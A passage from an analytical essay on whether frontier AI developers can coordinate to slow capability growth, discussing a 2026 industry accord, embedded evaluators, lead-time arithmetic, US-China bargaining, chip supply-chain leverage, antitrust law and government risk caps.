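3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties or supervising agency, names no auditors and doesn't define what they must test. The accord also lets each company develop AI as fast as it likes, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow development much.

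The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. Meta had not been prominent in the September exchange. Londono also welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation, though with questions left open, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026).

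Voluntary promises like these don't require a small group. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained safety commitments from 15 American AI companies, and Apple became the sixteenth the next year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). An agreement can have many members if it places little burden on each, as in Barrett's examples of treaties.

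### What the companies did after their promises

Anthropic appointed evaluators quickly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. It admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

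On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. The six-person team has office space and company computers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The team can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

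UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with only METR at the top. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish freely, while those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

These rights may be less useful than they seem, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's November study, including details of what had sped up Anthropic's research. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want those details. An evaluator could still report that a company is within a limit without explaining how its models work, but only if a limit exists and someone outside the company knows enough to check compliance.

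There is less evidence on the other signatories. In mid-October, UA.News still described OpenAI's embedded evaluators as a promise. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, as Gan notes, so a company could keep or break its word without outsiders being able to tell.

In the two months after they signed the accord, all three developers that have ever held Epoch's capability record released a new best model: Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had scrapped an earlier upgrade to Astra, and it had stopped training for two weeks in August. That stop was the clearest pause, but it came before Amodei's essay and the coordination, so it wasn't a result of the coordination.

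These releases don't show that anyone broke a promise, since Amodei had said that training would continue. They do show how hard it is to test a promise to pace that includes no number. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate, but most of that improvement came from work under way before September, so it is weak evidence against pacing. A fair test would compare the rate over the following year with the rate before the essay, and rivals would have to wait a year for the answer.

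In November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He reported that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

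Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic, it asks them to tell those companies which of its safety practices attracted them, and he finds that the companies then take an interest in those practices. But he concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy gives its rivals a reason to race towards superintelligence as well as towards good practices. Since Amodei admits that the strategy works to some extent from second place, thezvi doesn't think it justifies staying first.

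### Which promises other companies matched

The companies matched the part of Amodei's plan that would slow them down least. Anthropic offered evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI promised the same within days. Six companies then promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator, a weaker commitment because it doesn't specify how much the auditor can see. No company could match a limit on speed, because Anthropic had committed only to evaluator access and had made a speed limit depend on the whole industry.

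The promise got weaker as the group grew from one company to two and then to six. That fits the theory that larger groups find it harder to agree on anything that requires sacrifice, but it is weak evidence. The White House hosted the third round just after the president had rejected a slowdown, so even two companies might not have agreed on a speed limit there.

### How much delay a partial group can buy

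Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Whether a group of developers can gain that time depends on how far ahead they are of the nearest developer outside the group.

Suppose the group is L months ahead and slows to a fraction v of normal speed, while an outsider continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after

t = L/(1 − v)

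months. In that time the group has made vt months' worth of progress, so it has delayed the frontier by t − vt, which equals L. A group with a six-month lead could stop completely and lose its lead after six months. It could also go at half speed and lose it after twelve, having made six months of progress. Either way it gains six months, so slowing down more gently doesn't buy any more delay.

To gain a full year, a group would have to include every developer less than a year behind. By Epoch's June figures there were nine: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Only the first five, which are American, signed the accord. The other four are Chinese. Alibaba was the closest of these, seven months behind, so the five signatories could have gained about seven months if they had agreed to slow down together. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro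 was only 64 days behind when it was released in November, which would reduce the gain to about two months.

The calculation assumes that outsiders keep going at the same speed whatever the leaders do, which is probably too pessimistic. Followers learn partly by copying the leaders, so if the leaders slow down, there is less to copy. A developer that depends heavily on copying might close most of the gap and then slow down too. But a Chinese developer that needed to catch up for its own reasons might get more money from its government once overtaking looked possible.

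Open-weight models add a different difficulty, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't take back weights it has published. A related difficulty is that the accord's text covers companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them. Few companies train such models, but many deploy them, and the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that it remained to be seen whether the deployers would adopt the accord.

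Restraint by the American leaders would still have some value. Their next models would be the most capable in the world, so delaying them would also delay any new dangers that first appear at that level. It would do much less about the dangers that less capable models already pose, such as the attacks on the Firefox browser that the open-weight GLM-5.3 built in a test.

### Several companies inside two countries

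The nine companies may not all have to bargain with one another, because each answers to either the US or the Chinese government. Each government could in principle set a rule for its own companies and negotiate with the other government about it. That would split the problem into competition among the companies within each country, five in the United States and four in China, and negotiation between the two governments.

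In theory, this arrangement makes restraint much easier to sustain. In the simplest repeated game described earlier, nine equal players need a discount factor of at least 0.89 to sustain restraint, while two need only 0.50. Companies within each country wouldn't have to trust one another, because their government can punish any company that breaks the rule. China's government would have additional influence over Chinese developers that have taken state money.

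But governments are slower than companies. A developer can respond to a rival's release within weeks, while a law can take years, and the required discount factor looks easy to meet only if the players respond quickly. Each government would also have to observe laboratories on the other's territory. An American evaluator based at Anthropic is useful to OpenAI, and perhaps to the US government, but China has no obvious reason to believe that evaluator's reports.

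The two parts of the problem also interfere with each other. American companies want their government to set binding rules for all of them, but the government is reluctant because of China. Trump made this kind of argument in his remark about winning. Each government can cite the other's companies as a reason not to regulate its own, even if all the companies would accept a rule.

China's likely attitude depends on what Americans ask it to accept. Amodei wants time for safety work without giving up the American lead, and he wants to keep the export controls that restrict China's access to chips. In an essay on competition with China, Anthropic makes the same case at greater length, arguing that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. From the Chinese side, such an agreement would mean helping to preserve the American lead. Alberto quotes the Global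 Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and protect an American monopoly. The description is hostile, but the wish to stay ahead is explicit in the essay.

The US and Chinese governments have taken one small step. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, both of which Amodei applauded. A hotline can stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit anyone's training. It also carries reports of failures that have already happened, while an agreement on pace would need information about models still being trained.

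*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a more ambitious proposal from the Toda Peace Institute, responds to an earlier essay by Amodei. It argues that coordination among democracies can't be enough for risks on the scale he describes. It calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability, drawing on decades of experience with arms control. An international body would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. This would include countries that have no frontier developer but would suffer from an attack. It would also add many negotiators to a problem that two governments could mostly settle between themselves.

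The threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might keep the United States and China cooperating, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The AI Futures Project, the group of forecasters mentioned earlier, is among those that have outlined this harsher method. Such an attack would punish a breach without a court or a treaty body, but a false alarm would lead to an act of war, so good information matters even more than it does among companies.

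### Acting through fewer suppliers

If nine developers are too many to supervise, a government might supervise their suppliers instead. Akimitsu measured concentration at each stage of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, introduced earlier, and found that concentration rises steeply towards the raw materials. The last column shows how many equal-sized firms, or countries for gallium, would give the same index.

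| Stage | Index | Equal competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | About 9,800 | 1.0 |

Working through cloud providers offers little advantage over dealing with the developers. The cloud market is about as concentrated as one with seven equal firms, and some of the largest providers, such as Google and Amazon, train their own models. Chip production is much more promising. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, another does close to 90% of the advanced packaging, and three make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory. According to earlier research that Akimitsu also cites, computing power is unusually suitable for regulation because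 chips are physical objects that a government can detect, count and withhold.

A government could therefore require chip makers to report who buys large numbers of chips, limit the total number sold, or refuse sales to developers outside an agreement. Refusing sales is the penalty suggested earlier for holdouts.

Withholding chips would be a crude way to set a pace, though. A tax on an input such as packaging wouldn't do much, because the input is only a small part of the finished product's price. Akimitsu concludes that the threat is losing the input altogether. Developers that lost access to new chips would also keep those they already had. In Gan's model, research at a given level of capability speeds up with the square root of the computing power used for it, so halving that power slows research by only about 29%. Better algorithms would offset part of that slowdown.

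The same chips can also be used for research or for serving customers, so a developer with half as many could protect its research by serving fewer people. Gan's common rule limits the share of computing power that goes to research. A supplier can't enforce that limit by counting deliveries, so somebody still has to inspect how developers use their chips.

The most concentrated suppliers are mostly outside the reach of any one government. The printing machines come from the Netherlands, and most of the packaging takes place in Taiwan. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach these stages, which leaves export controls and industrial policy. The United States has used export controls against China, but it would need Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to use them against everyone, including its own companies. China has leverage further up the supply chain because it produces almost all of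 the world's gallium and refines most of its rare earths. It could respond to restrictions on chips by restricting the materials that go into them. Supervising fewer firms would therefore still depend on the American and Chinese governments.

Nvidia, the supplier that did sign the accord, has no commercial reason to help slow its customers. Its promise concerns safety controls and audits and does not limit its sales.

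### Why an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing between rivals without asking whether it did any good. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

If developers agree to delay a better model, none of them has to spend money competing with it, which is also what a cartel would want. Governments have acted against such agreements before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

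A good motive may not be a defence. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a group can't justify a restriction by arguing that competition is itself harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

The law is more lenient toward joint research and technical standards. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as Gan explains, the authorities apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and the development of standards. If a venture notifies the government, the Act also protects it from the triple damages that private plaintiffs can normally win. Developers could probably use the Act to run a joint laboratory for safety research or to write a common test for dangerous abilities.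 A speed limit fits the Act badly, because its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research. A speed limit could still be legal, but the companies would have to defend it without the Act's protection.

Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that even the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. It also reported that plaintiffs had already sued over the developers' alleged coordination to pace AI, though no one has shown that the developers agreed to do this.

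One reply is that companies could keep safety separate from commercial matters by leaving customers, prices and release dates out of their meetings and giving confidential figures only to an evaluator. Gan adds that a shared limit on research would at first have the opposite effect from a cartel's limit on output, because companies could use the freed computing power to serve customers. But better AI models would arrive later, and Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. The separation works well for audits, incident reports and tests, but less well for limits on speed, because how fast a company improves its product is a commercial matter.

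Critics think pacing would protect incumbents even if it were legal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies because they can't afford the burden as easily as established ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. Karpf thinks a company in that position shouldn't set the pace or police itself.

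The magazine's evidence is uneven. It reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, whereas Anthropic described an investment of at least that much by each company. But cost is a reasonable concern, since a billion dollars is half of what Reflection AI, one of the better-funded newcomers, raised in 2025. A rule that exempted small developers until they got near the frontier would address much of this concern.

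Whether pacing protects the leaders also depends on the type of limit. If everyone slows to half speed, a developer ten months behind needs 20 months to reach the leader's current position, and the leader is still ahead by then. A limit that applies only to the leaders lets the others catch up. Something like that seems to have happened in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back models and their competitors gained on them. The critics' charge is therefore strongest against a common speed limit, which is also the kind that Gan's model favours.

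### A rule set by a government

Developers can avoid much of the legal problem by asking for a law. American companies can legally lobby together for a rule that restrains them all, even if it reduces competition, and a company that obeys the rule isn't conspiring with anyone. A law would also bind developers that would rather not take part. But it would apply only within the United States, so it would have the same gap as the accord unless China adopted something similar.

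Legislation in progress by late October mostly followed the accord. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, covers internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. States had also been passing laws, including one on safety audits in Illinois and one in California that creates a process for validating AI auditors. None of these measures, as the firm describes them, limits the speed of AI development. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027. One of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, so the force would be well placed to tell developers what that law lets them discuss with each other.

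Gan describes a stronger rule that the AI Futures Project has proposed for American companies. Each company would have to make a safety case, which argues from evidence that its next step is safe enough. Third-party assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would cap it. In the project's example with three frontier companies, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are the forecasters' judgments. Gan's common rule on research lowers the same 75% to 6%, but in a model that assumes the rule works perfectly.

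A cap on risk has an advantage over a speed limit, because a company that makes its models safer can go faster. But the cap depends heavily on the assessors, who would have to estimate a risk that experts disagree about by a factor of ten or more. The total risk also depends on the number of companies. If each may run a 5% risk and the risks are independent, the total is 14% for three companies and 30% for seven. To keep the total at 14% with seven companies, the government would have to lower each company's cap to about 2.2%.
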